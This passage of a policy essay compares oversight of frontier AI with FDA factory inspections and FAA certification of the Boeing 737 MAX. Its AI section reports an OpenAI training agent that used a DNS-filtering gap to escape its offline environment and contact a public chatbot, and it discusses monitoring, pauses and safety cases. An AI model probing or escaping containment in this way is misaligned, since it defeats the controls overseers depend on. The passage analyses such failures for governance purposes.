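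OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives more detail. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use them for real work, and the models can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

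Internal deployment is the nearest equivalent to a test flight or an early drug trial, and it can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when a few employees used it. The model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

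The important difference is that an aircraft company needs the FAA's permission for an experimental flight, while OpenAI reviews its own internal deployments. The FRONTIER Act would not change this. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use would not trigger a public report on the model. Large developers would instead send the government a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and a model could do a lot inside a company between summaries.

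Limits on where a model can act are also harder to enforce than limits on where a plane can fly. The FAA can keep a test aircraft over a desert, where a crash would endanger few people, but a model with internet access can't be kept away from people in the same way.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A permit for internal deployment would still come too late for some risks, because they can arise during training. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

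OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the job about two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps (company statement quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI announced this wider pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1. It was the second such halt in three months (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

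No test at release would have found this problem, because the fault was in the company's network and OpenAI abandoned the training run, so there may never be a finished model to submit for approval. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and the company's service for developers kept running throughout. This suggests that a regulator could also stop training without cutting off the public.

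The comparison with drug trials does not fit training, because a capable model can act on outside systems while the developer is still training it. A company can make a new compound in its laboratory without the FDA's permission, because the main danger begins when people take it. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which researchers cited as a precedent in 2023, are a closer match.

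OpenAI has come to favor checks at this stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make one as rigorous for AI, because new abilities bring new complexity. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* also asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation.

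The September incident shows how such a document can be wrong. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the assumption about access was false. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer to strengthen its research environments and test them with attacks. The gap was still there in September, and an outside inspector might well have missed it too.

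A training permit would therefore need to do more than confirm that a barrier exists. It could also require monitoring and set a maximum time for the developer to stop a run. OpenAI's research systems can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The permit would also have to specify who decides when training resumes. The FDA decides when a drug trial it has blocked can resume, whereas OpenAI alone made the decision to resume training in October.

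## Whether factory inspections make drugs better

The case for approving organizations depends on inspectors being able to recognize a badly run factory and get it to improve. The FDA has graded thousands of factory inspections, and researchers have compared the grades with later recalls, later inspections and reports of harm to patients.

These comparisons can address three separate questions: whether a bad grade predicts bad products, whether inspections improve a factory, and whether patients suffer when a factory fails. Inspection results might predict bad products even if inspections don't prevent them. A factory can also fail an inspection over paperwork alone.

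### Inspection grades and later recalls

The most direct evidence that inspections predict bad products comes from medical device factories, which the FDA also inspects. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used seven years of data to compare the grade from each inspection with the factory's risk of a later recall. Bad grades reliably predicted recalls when the inspector was new to the factory, but not when the same inspector returned. About a third of the 4,767 inspections were such repeat visits.

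Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall was also 21 percent higher when the same person inspected a factory a second time, and 57 percent higher after a third visit. Ball suggested in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that inspectors may become complacent. The researchers thought that rotating inspectors could make the grades more informative and reduce recalls.

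Complacency is only one possible explanation. The FDA may send an inspector back to a factory because it is already worried about the place. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, because the company usually decides whether to recall a device, and a conscientious company may do so more readily than a careless one. The results might also be different for drug factories.

The grade a drug factory receives from an FDA inspection depends partly on the inspector. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug factories by 783 FDA inspectors between 1990 and 2003. They allowed for the factory's products, its previous grade and the reason for the visit. About 18 percent of the inspectors they could examine individually still differed significantly from the average inspector in how likely they were to give "Official Action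 Indicated", the worst of the FDA's three grades. One of them raised the chance of that grade by 44 percentage points.

Inspectors' training and experience also affected the grades they gave. Inspectors who had taken a course on sterilization were more likely to give the worst grade, while those who had taken one on making active ingredients were less likely to. An inspector who had done ten inspections in the past year was about 20 percentage points more likely to give the worst grade than one who had done five. Experience from the year before that generally had no significant effect, so inspectors may lose the skill quickly. These estimates are rough because they come from a draft of the article that Macher and colleagues published in 2011.

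The study has no independent measure of the factories' quality, so it cannot show whether the strict inspectors were right. Either way, two equally good factories can get different grades from different inspectors. Macher and colleagues suggest that this discourages companies from improving their manufacturing. A company that keeps an old process can point out that the last inspector accepted it, but if it adopts a new one, it faces another inspection, perhaps by a stricter inspector.

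The problem seems to have lasted. In June 2024, members of Congress complained to the FDA that some of its inspectors in India and China consistently found violations while others found none, according to *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*.

### What a comparison of grades can show

Researchers often use inspection results as a stand-in for quality because they have nothing better. In *Contract manufacturing and quality risk*, Gray, Roth and Tomlin define "quality risk" as a factory's tendency to operate out of compliance with required procedures, which does not measure the quality of the drugs themselves.

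Gray, Roth and Leiblein used a similar measure to study the effects of moving production offshore. They compared factories in Puerto Rico with those on the US mainland, using FDA inspection reports from 1994 to 2007. The comparison is useful because the FDA applies the same law in both places. The Puerto Rican factories had a higher risk of quality problems. Fierce Pharma reported that the difference did not depend on a factory's distance from headquarters, local education levels or whether other drug factories were nearby. The researchers concluded that cultural differences, including language, were interfering with the training of local workers.

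This explanation rests mainly on ruling out others, so it is less certain than the difference itself. Language could also affect the inspection, since an English-speaking inspector may find it harder to follow what happens in a Spanish-speaking factory. Gray called the result a "small practical difference for consumers" in Taylor, *Offshoring pharma manufacturing increases risk, says study*, though even a slightly higher chance of error can be a serious problem for a company.

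Brazil's drug regulator inspected factories in 41 countries in 2015 and 2016, and its results did not split neatly between rich and poor countries. According to *Quality of medicines*, 26 percent of its inspections in France were unsatisfactory, compared with 15 percent in India, 11 percent in the United States and none in Germany. But the French and Indian figures are each based on only six failed inspections, and the factories a regulator chooses to visit may not be typical of their country.

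### Surprise inspections in India

Managers who know when inspectors are coming can prepare their factories. The FDA has traditionally inspected American drug factories with little or no warning but given factories in India and China weeks or months of notice, partly because its inspectors needed visas and travel arrangements. It tried short-notice inspections in India in 2014 and 2015 and uncovered serious problems, but then ended the program.

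The FDA began another trial in India in March 2022. Congress provided $10 million and told the agency to compare announced and unannounced inspections, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. Some factories get at least eight weeks' notice and others get 72 hours or less, sometimes under an hour, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. By May 2024, the FDA had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It plans to complete about 250 announced and 250 unannounced inspections across the two countries.

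Surprise visits have practical drawbacks. In the first phase, inspectors arrived at one Indian factory and found it had gone out of business. Staff at another, which was already on an import alert, said they were not ready for an inspection. In both cases the FDA sent its inspectors to a different factory the next day.

Early results suggest that advance notice greatly affects inspection grades. Ball's *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025) described a working paper that compared inspections of the same Indian factories before and during the trial. The odds of the worst grade were nearly 250 percent higher when inspectors came unannounced. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10 percent of announced inspections ended in the worst grade, that increase would mean that about 28 percent of unannounced inspections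 did.

Comparing each factory with itself removes the possibility that the surprise visits went to worse factories. But other things changed at about the same time. The FDA sent two inspectors on each surprise visit for safety, but only one on most earlier inspections, and two people may find more problems. The pandemic had also interrupted inspections in India, so some factories may have become worse since their last announced visit. The FDA could account for both changes by comparing surprise inspections with announced ones from the same period, but it had started only 20 announced inspections in India by May 2024.

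In May 2025, before the trial had ended, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories making food, drugs and other medical products. FDA officials said they had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had time to prepare. They also planned to clarify the rules under which inspectors refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

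The FDA needs enough inspectors to carry out this policy. GAO found that four of the FDA's seven inspector posts in India and seven of its nine in China were vacant in June 2024. In less than three years, the FDA hired 105 people into its main group of about 230 inspectors and lost 105. Outsourced Pharma (2025) reported that layoffs in April 2025 removed dozens of support staff, some of whom the FDA later rehired. FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections* also points to diplomatic and legal obstacles, since the agency is operating in another country.

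Indian factories' inspection results have improved over a longer period. The share of inspections ending in the worst grade fell from 12 percent in 2015 to 8 percent in 2025, even though visits became more frequent and less predictable, according to Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026). This does not contradict the working paper, because Indian factories may have improved overall and still do worse on surprise visits than on announced ones.

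### Whether inspections improve a factory

In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen studied FDA inspection records from drug factories around the world. They found that factories commonly become less careful about following their quality procedures over time, and that an inspection halts the decline. Some factories decline much faster than others. Anand told the Illinois News Bureau that this makes products less consistent, so someone has to check that people are still following the procedures.

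The FDA tries to visit risky factories sooner, so bad factories should have short gaps between inspections. That would tend to hide a decline over long gaps rather than create the appearance of one, which is one reason to trust this result. Macher and colleagues also found more violations after longer gaps, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between the factories inspected most often. Both studies measure compliance as inspectors judged it, so neither shows that the drugs themselves got worse and then recovered.

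During the pandemic, the FDA's drug inspections fell from 1,671 in the 2019 fiscal year to 365 in 2021, and its inspections in India fell from 305 to nine. Cuddy and colleagues studied inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that factories complied less well when more time had passed since the last visit (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*). Ridley, another of the researchers, said in Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* that the number of days spent inspecting had recovered, but inspectors were visiting fewer factories, especially abroad.

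The share of inspections ending in the worst grade rose from 13 percent in 2019 to 30 percent in 2021, but the number of worst grades did not rise. The higher percentage therefore does not show that factories became much worse without supervision. The FDA had postponed most routine visits and kept many of those prompted by a complaint or another sign of trouble, so a larger share of the factories it visited were ones it already suspected.

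Selection is the main obstacle to measuring the effect of inspections. If a regulator visits bad factories every year and good ones every five years, the most heavily inspected factories will be the ones that make the worst drugs. Anyone who simply compared visits with defects might then conclude that inspections do harm.

*Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (2025) tries to separate the effect of a factory's inspection grade from the condition of the factory that earned it. It uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the grade but has no other connection with what happens at the factory later. In the study, the worst grade reduced the risk of a later shortage, and milder grades had smaller benefits. Wang, one of the researchers, told the Gies College of Business (2025) that factories typically improve their processes once an inspection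 exposes a problem, which also makes production more reliable.

This is the best causal evidence that a bad grade leads to improvement, though it has two limits. Researchers can argue that an instrument is connected with the outcome only through the grade, but they cannot fully prove it. And a factory that avoids shortages is producing reliably, which doesn't necessarily mean its drugs are safe.

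Fear of losing customers does not appear to be why factories improve. *In Defense of the Middleman* (Ishitani, 2025) matched FDA inspection reports and recall notices from 2000 to 2022 with purchases of generic drugs. After a recall, purchases of the drug by wholesalers and pharmacies fell by 60 percent, and the effect lasted up to ten years. After a failed inspection, purchases barely changed, even when the factory had received the worst grade. Ishitani concluded that these buyers care more about whether a supplier can deliver than about quality as such. If so, most of the pressure to fix the problems behind a failed inspection has to come from the regulator, which can, for example, refuse to approve new drugs from the factory.

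That pressure often fails to produce lasting improvement. Ishitani found that for up to a decade after a recall or failed inspection, a drug remained about twice as likely as the average drug to have another. This may be partly because the FDA looks more closely after the first failure. Ishitani also counted the middle inspection grade as a failure. By that measure, 57 percent of factories failed at least once, but only 28 percent ever received the worst grade.

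### Reports of harm from generic drugs

None of this shows how often a failed inspection means that patients suffer. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* They compared generic drugs that were made in different countries but had the same active ingredient and form, such as a tablet, and were taken the same way. They reasoned that, because the designs were equivalent, differences in safety probably came from manufacturing.

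The study covered 2,443 drugs. Those made in India had 54 percent more reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalization, disability or death, than those made in the United States, according to ScienceAlert. The Kelley School of Business attributed the difference to older generics. Gray suggested in IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India* that older drugs keep getting cheaper, and that competition to hold down costs may lead companies to compromise on quality.

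The FDA's database of adverse events is the weak point in this evidence. Anyone can report a suspected reaction without showing that the drug caused it, and the database does not record how many people took each drug. If one company's version has twice as many users as another's, it may get twice as many reports even if the two are equally safe. A version taken mainly by older or sicker patients will also get more reports.

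Ball, who worked on the study, told the Senate that such imperfections should be random and would make a real difference harder to detect. This is right if the errors are unrelated to where the drug was made, but they might not be. A cheap Indian version could be sold in different pharmacies and to different patients than an American one, and a doctor who distrusts Indian drugs may be quicker to report a reaction to one. The result is a good reason to investigate further, but 54 percent is not a reliable estimate of the extra harm.

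According to the Deccan Herald, an association of 23 Indian drug companies replied that the FDA applies the same standards to generics from both countries and that Indian factories face far greater scrutiny. Equal standards do not refute the finding, because factories can follow the same rules with different degrees of care. Gray accepted that there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States. The South First cautioned that the results do not mean that all Indian drugs are poor or that Americans should stop buying them.

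The study also compares countries, not factories that passed and failed inspections. If its result is correct, the FDA's approvals and inspections did not make the two groups of drugs equally safe, but the result does not show how safe the drugs would have been without them. Ball also mentioned that drugs from Indian factories with announced inspections had more serious adverse events than drugs from similar American factories with unannounced ones. The factories differed in both country and advance notice, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

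### Testing the drugs themselves

Chemical tests avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on an inspector's judgment or a doctor's decision to file a report. In 2020, FDA scientists reported that all 252 samples they tested of difficult-to-make drugs met US standards for the amount of active ingredient in each dose and for how the drug dissolves. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a small share of bad drugs. If 1.2 percent of such drugs were defective, a random sample of 252 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing none.

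Outside laboratories say they can be faster than regulators. Clark (2026) told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that independent chemical testing had reached a conclusion in weeks that had otherwise taken years, and had also identified the cause of the problem. A single success described by the people who did the testing is weak evidence of how often such tests find faults or raise false alarms. Tests can also miss a contaminant that nobody thought to look for.

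Better data would help, but researchers can seldom trace a patient's illness to a factory. KFF Health News' *Tainted Drugs* reported that no US government agency tracks illnesses from defective drugs unless they are part of a major outbreak in hospitals. Scattered cases look unrelated, and drug companies do not have to disclose which factory made which product. The FDA has this information but keeps it confidential, so Noh and colleagues had to infer it from thousands of drug labels.

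When inspectors find violations at a factory whose drugs harmed patients, they may have inspected it because of the harm. In December 2022, the FDA began investigating drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops that had blinded or killed some patients. Its inspectors then found that the factory had not followed its procedures for keeping out microbes, according to GAO. A collection of such cases would overstate how well violations predict harm, because it would leave out factories that had similar violations but harmed no one.

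### Heparin, Ranbaxy and valsartan

Three well-known failures show different ways in which a regulator's checks can break down.

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In early 2008, American patients began to have severe allergic reactions to heparin sold by the US company Baxter. Duke Fuqua puts the number of US deaths at 81. The active ingredient came from a factory in China that the FDA had never inspected, because officials had confused it with one that had a similar name.

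An earlier inspection might not have prevented the deaths. FDA inspectors found serious problems at the factory when they finally visited in February 2008, but the contaminant probably entered the supply before the raw material arrived there. It was a cheap substance that resembled heparin closely enough to pass the standard tests, so an inspector might have criticized the factory's control of its suppliers without discovering the substitution. Regulators made lasting changes to product testing as well as inspections, requiring tests that could tell the two substances apart.

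Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, falsified the records on which both checks depend. A drug company has to store samples and test them at intervals, for instance after three, six and nine months, to show how long the drug lasts. Ranbaxy sometimes ran several of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, then reported the dates they were due as the dates it had done them. An employee, Dinesh Thakur, reported the company to the FDA in 2005. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

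Inspectors can catch this kind of fraud by checking the original laboratory records, but they have only a few days on site and the company knows the records far better than they do. In this case an insider provided the decisive information. The fraud also weakens some of the research on inspections, because a factory with false but tidy records may get a better grade than one that records its mistakes honestly.

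Drug tests and a factory inspection both failed to detect a contaminant in valsartan, a blood pressure drug. Several years before the contamination was discovered, the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai had changed how it made the active ingredient. Under some conditions, the new process also produced NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in people. The standard tests did not cover NDMA because nobody expected it. FDA inspectors visited the factory in 2017 and criticized how it handled unexplained test results, but the contamination came to light only in June 2018, after a customer asked about an unknown substance it had found in its own tests. Recalls followed around the world.

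The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of valsartan from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer. Roughly 3,000 of those people would develop cancer at some point anyway. No doctor could tell which case the drug caused, and no count of adverse events would reveal it. A factory can therefore cause harm that doesn't show up in the data researchers use to judge inspections.

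### How much the evidence supports

The evidence is fairly strong that inspection grades contain some information about quality, and that they depend on the inspector as well as the factory. Surprise visits probably reveal more than announced ones, although the best estimate of the difference comes from an unpublished paper and may be too high. The evidence that inspections improve compliance is moderate. Several studies find an improvement, but most measure it with another inspection.

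There is much weaker evidence that inspections save patients from harm, partly because the studies cannot measure deterrence. Every company that legally supplies the US market knows that the FDA might inspect its factories, so researchers have no comparable group of factories that didn't face this threat. A company may keep its factory clean for years because it fears an inspection that never comes. Comparing recently inspected factories with others would miss this benefit.

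The FDA could produce better evidence on whether inspections improve drugs without leaving dangerous factories uninspected. In 2019 it oversaw about 4,200 factories and carried out about 1,700 inspections, so many factories already have to wait. It could choose at random which lower-risk factories to visit first, then buy and test drugs from those it had visited and those still waiting.

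## What aviation accidents show about each certificate

Investigators can usually work out why an airliner failed, but it is much harder to work out why a badly made drug did. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents come close to testing product approval and organization approval separately. In 2018 and 2019, two of the aircraft crashed mainly because of a dangerous feature of the approved design. In January 2024, another lost part of its fuselage because Boeing's factory had not followed the design.

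### The software behind the crashes

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and when its nose was already too high, it could tend to rise further. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The software relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

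Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. False readings had triggered MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. The captain later reported several warnings but didn't mention cutting the power, so the next crew lacked an important clue. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

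Other certified organizations also performed badly. A Florida repair station had rebuilt the faulty sensor that a mechanic fitted to the Lion Air plane the day before the crash. The FAA later revoked the station's certificate after finding that it had failed to keep proper records for almost ten years. A better repair station might have prevented the first crash, but an airliner should be able to survive one faulty sensor.

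### How Boeing assessed the danger

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that in 2016 the company extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer more than four times as far. Boeing assumed pilots would recognize a malfunction within one second and respond correctly in another three. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome.

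The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the certification. Their report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), criticizes the four-second assumption in detail. The figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the panel could find no studies to support it. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the failure. The Lion Air crew was not expecting it and also had to deal with several confusing alarms.

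In a revised assessment in 2016, Boeing concluded that the malfunction would be "catastrophic", the worst category, if pilots took more than ten seconds to react. But by assuming that they would react in four seconds, the company could give the malfunction a lower rating and avoid a more demanding safety analysis.

Boeing also made a questionable calculation about how often MCAS might fail. The malfunction was rated "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, so its probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing put the chance of the aircraft being in the relevant part of its flight range at 1 in 1,000, and counted this towards the limit. The system itself could then fail with a probability of up to 1 in 10,000, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 is 1 in 10 million.

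JATR considered this calculation a misuse of the 1-in-1,000 figure, which was meant for choosing flight tests. The calculation would be sound only if the malfunction were harmless the rest of the time. In both crashes, however, a false reading set off MCAS within minutes of an ordinary takeoff.

### What the FAA delegated and what it did not know

In late 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to a Boeing unit whose employees act for the agency. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all 91. These figures come from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, described in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*.

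The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency had at first kept oversight of MCAS because it was new, according to ATW's *FAA details Boeing 737 MAX MCAS oversight handover*. FAA staff also took part in 133 of the 297 certification flight tests. But the FAA engineer who recommended delegating the review of MCAS did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful.

FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers assessing the system did not. The official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual thought MCAS still worked as originally designed. Boeing never gave the FAA the revised hazard assessment or an earlier analysis that described a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. It treated the earlier analysis as an internal document that it did not have to submit.

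Some of this was deliberate. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing officials decided to present MCAS as a change to an existing system so that the FAA would not require more pilot training. Southwest Airlines, an important customer, wanted its pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (Gates, 2021) also cites the inspector general's final report, which found that the FAA's Boeing oversight office had 47 staff, while Boeing's delegated unit had 1,500. Only 25 of the FAA's 47 were engineers or technical project managers.

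Boeing's approvers were not very independent either. The inspector general found that the same engineer had sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to World of Aviation. Managers had also pressed approvers to finish without enough time for a review. Boeing later settled with the FAA for $1.21 million over two cases of alleged pressure on or interference with members of the unit, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

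JATR thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly, and it did not simply blame delegation for the crashes. Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups at the FAA. The panel believed that if the agency's technical staff had understood the whole system, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would likely have exposed the danger. An FAA engineer who kept the review instead of delegating it, but knew only about the original MCAS, might have approved the system too.

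### An aircraft that followed the process

According to the DOT inspector general's final report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, senior Republicans on the House committee, had concluded the same from the inspector general's earlier timeline, and said that the assumptions behind the decisions needed another look (AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*). The committee's Democratic staff concluded that two crashes of a "compliant" aircraft in five months proved the rules themselves were fundamentally flawed.

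Even though the process was followed, nobody assessed MCAS against a relevant rule on cockpit equipment, because Boeing did not identify the rule as applying to it. The rules for amended designs also require a company to examine only its changes and the areas they affect, and JATR found that these rules dealt poorly with how changes interact. The FAA relied on Boeing to point out significant changes, so MCAS, which Boeing had played down, received little scrutiny.

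The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Managers were still reviewing the report when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed two months later. In its later review of Boeing's repairs, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated nose-down commands first among the safety issues. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rose too high.

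Even the recertification was not fully independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The door plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening for an emergency exit that some airlines do not need. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

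The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), concluded that four bolts had been missing from the door plug since before the plane was delivered. The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the bolts in place. Workers there opened the plug to repair nearby rivets, and someone later closed it without putting the bolts back. The plug could then move up a fraction of an inch on each flight until it came free.

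Boeing's procedures required a "removal record" whenever someone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. This record would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and triggered a new inspection. Nobody created one, so inspectors did not check the plug after it was closed. The door team members on duty when the plug was opened had never opened one, and no door team member was on duty when it was closed. Investigators could not establish who had opened it.

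Between 2013 and 2023, Boeing made 11 substantial revisions to its instructions for removing parts. From 2018 to 2023, it reported nine violations involving those instructions to the FAA, and the FAA found seven more. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but violations continued. In July 2023, less than six months before the accident, Boeing reminded all employees about the paperwork.

In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instructions. The agency's risk-rating tool was little help. It put all three of Boeing's main assembly sites in the highest category, as it always would for factories with so much production and so many models and suppliers. Inspectors told the safety board they did not know how the tool identified particular risks.

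After the accident, the FAA examined 737 Max production more closely and found more problems. Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024) reports that Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37 percent, and that its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, failed seven of 13. The FAA's head said the problems went beyond paperwork and included how workers handled tools and the order in which they did the work. These figures do not show that the factory had become worse since the earlier audits, because this time the FAA was looking for problems.

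The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also named the FAA's ineffective inspections and audit planning as a contributing cause. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA (CBS News).

### Whether separate certificates helped

Separating design from production made it easier to target the response to each accident. Every MAX had the same dangerous software, so regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing changed the design. Inspecting factories or sensors would not have been enough. After the door plug accident, the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s until their plugs were inspected. By January 31, 2024, all but four had been checked, and every aircraft inspected had its bolts installed. The FAA could then let the fleet fly while it dealt with problems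 at the factory, including by limiting Boeing's production.

The design and production problems were not completely separate, because Boeing also redesigned the plug to make sure that workers close it completely. The NTSB wants existing aircraft retrofitted once the FAA has certified the change. The original plug met the rules, but its design allowed several flights without the bolts before anyone could see a problem.

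The certificates were less useful for preventing the accidents. The clearest false assurance came from delegation, where the FAA trusted Boeing as an organization instead of examining a new system itself. The 737's long record may have added to that trust, though it was little evidence about software that earlier models did not have.

A final check by the FAA did not prevent the door plug accident. In November 2019 the agency said that its inspectors would examine stored MAXs before delivery (Leeham News, *FAA assumes MAX inspections, won't slow deliveries, agency says*, 2019). It kept full control of MAX airworthiness certificates until September 2025, so an FAA inspector presumably cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft. With no record that the door plug had been removed, the inspector had no particular reason to look for missing bolts.

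From that September, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA found that its results were similar to Boeing's, and in July 2026 it allowed Boeing to certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA said this would let its inspectors look for defects earlier in production, which makes sense after an accident caused by a mistake on the production line. The similar results are encouraging, but they could also mean that both sides were missing the same faults.

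The design fixes of 2019 and 2020 did little to solve the factory's continuing problems with removing parts. Boeing had mishandled MCAS and was also responsible for training the factory workers. A regulator that treats an accident as a failure of one certificate may therefore miss weaknesses in the company that also affect the other.

### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress enacted its reforms on December 27, 2020. The law required companies to disclose safety-critical information, restricted delegation, gave whistleblowers more protection, and let the FAA impose larger penalties on manufacturers that pressure their delegated staff. It also required a safety management standard for manufacturers, which the FAA did not finalize until 2024.

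Boeing had a voluntary safety management system that the FAA had accepted. The NTSB found that the system was immature in the two years before the accident and had not identified the risk of an error like the one with the door plug. The FAA did not inspect how the system worked, and most of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not yet been trained on such systems.

The law also called for an expert panel on Boeing's safety processes, which began work in March 2023. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and held over 250 interviews. Its findings, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024, seven weeks after the door plug accident. The panel found that Boeing's written safety procedures followed the international and FAA models. An auditor who read only those documents might have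 rated the company well, but the panel also found that the procedures were complicated, kept changing and confused employees.

Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit, whose employees approve work on the FAA's behalf, to make retaliation against them harder. The review panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still punish approvers through their pay or furlough rankings. Employees also doubted that they could report problems safely. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

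Reform has been slow in other areas. The DOT OIG page for its 2021 report lists two of the report's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to old designs. The FAA nonetheless cleared the largest version of the MAX in October 2026, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

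### Whether audited airlines have fewer accidents

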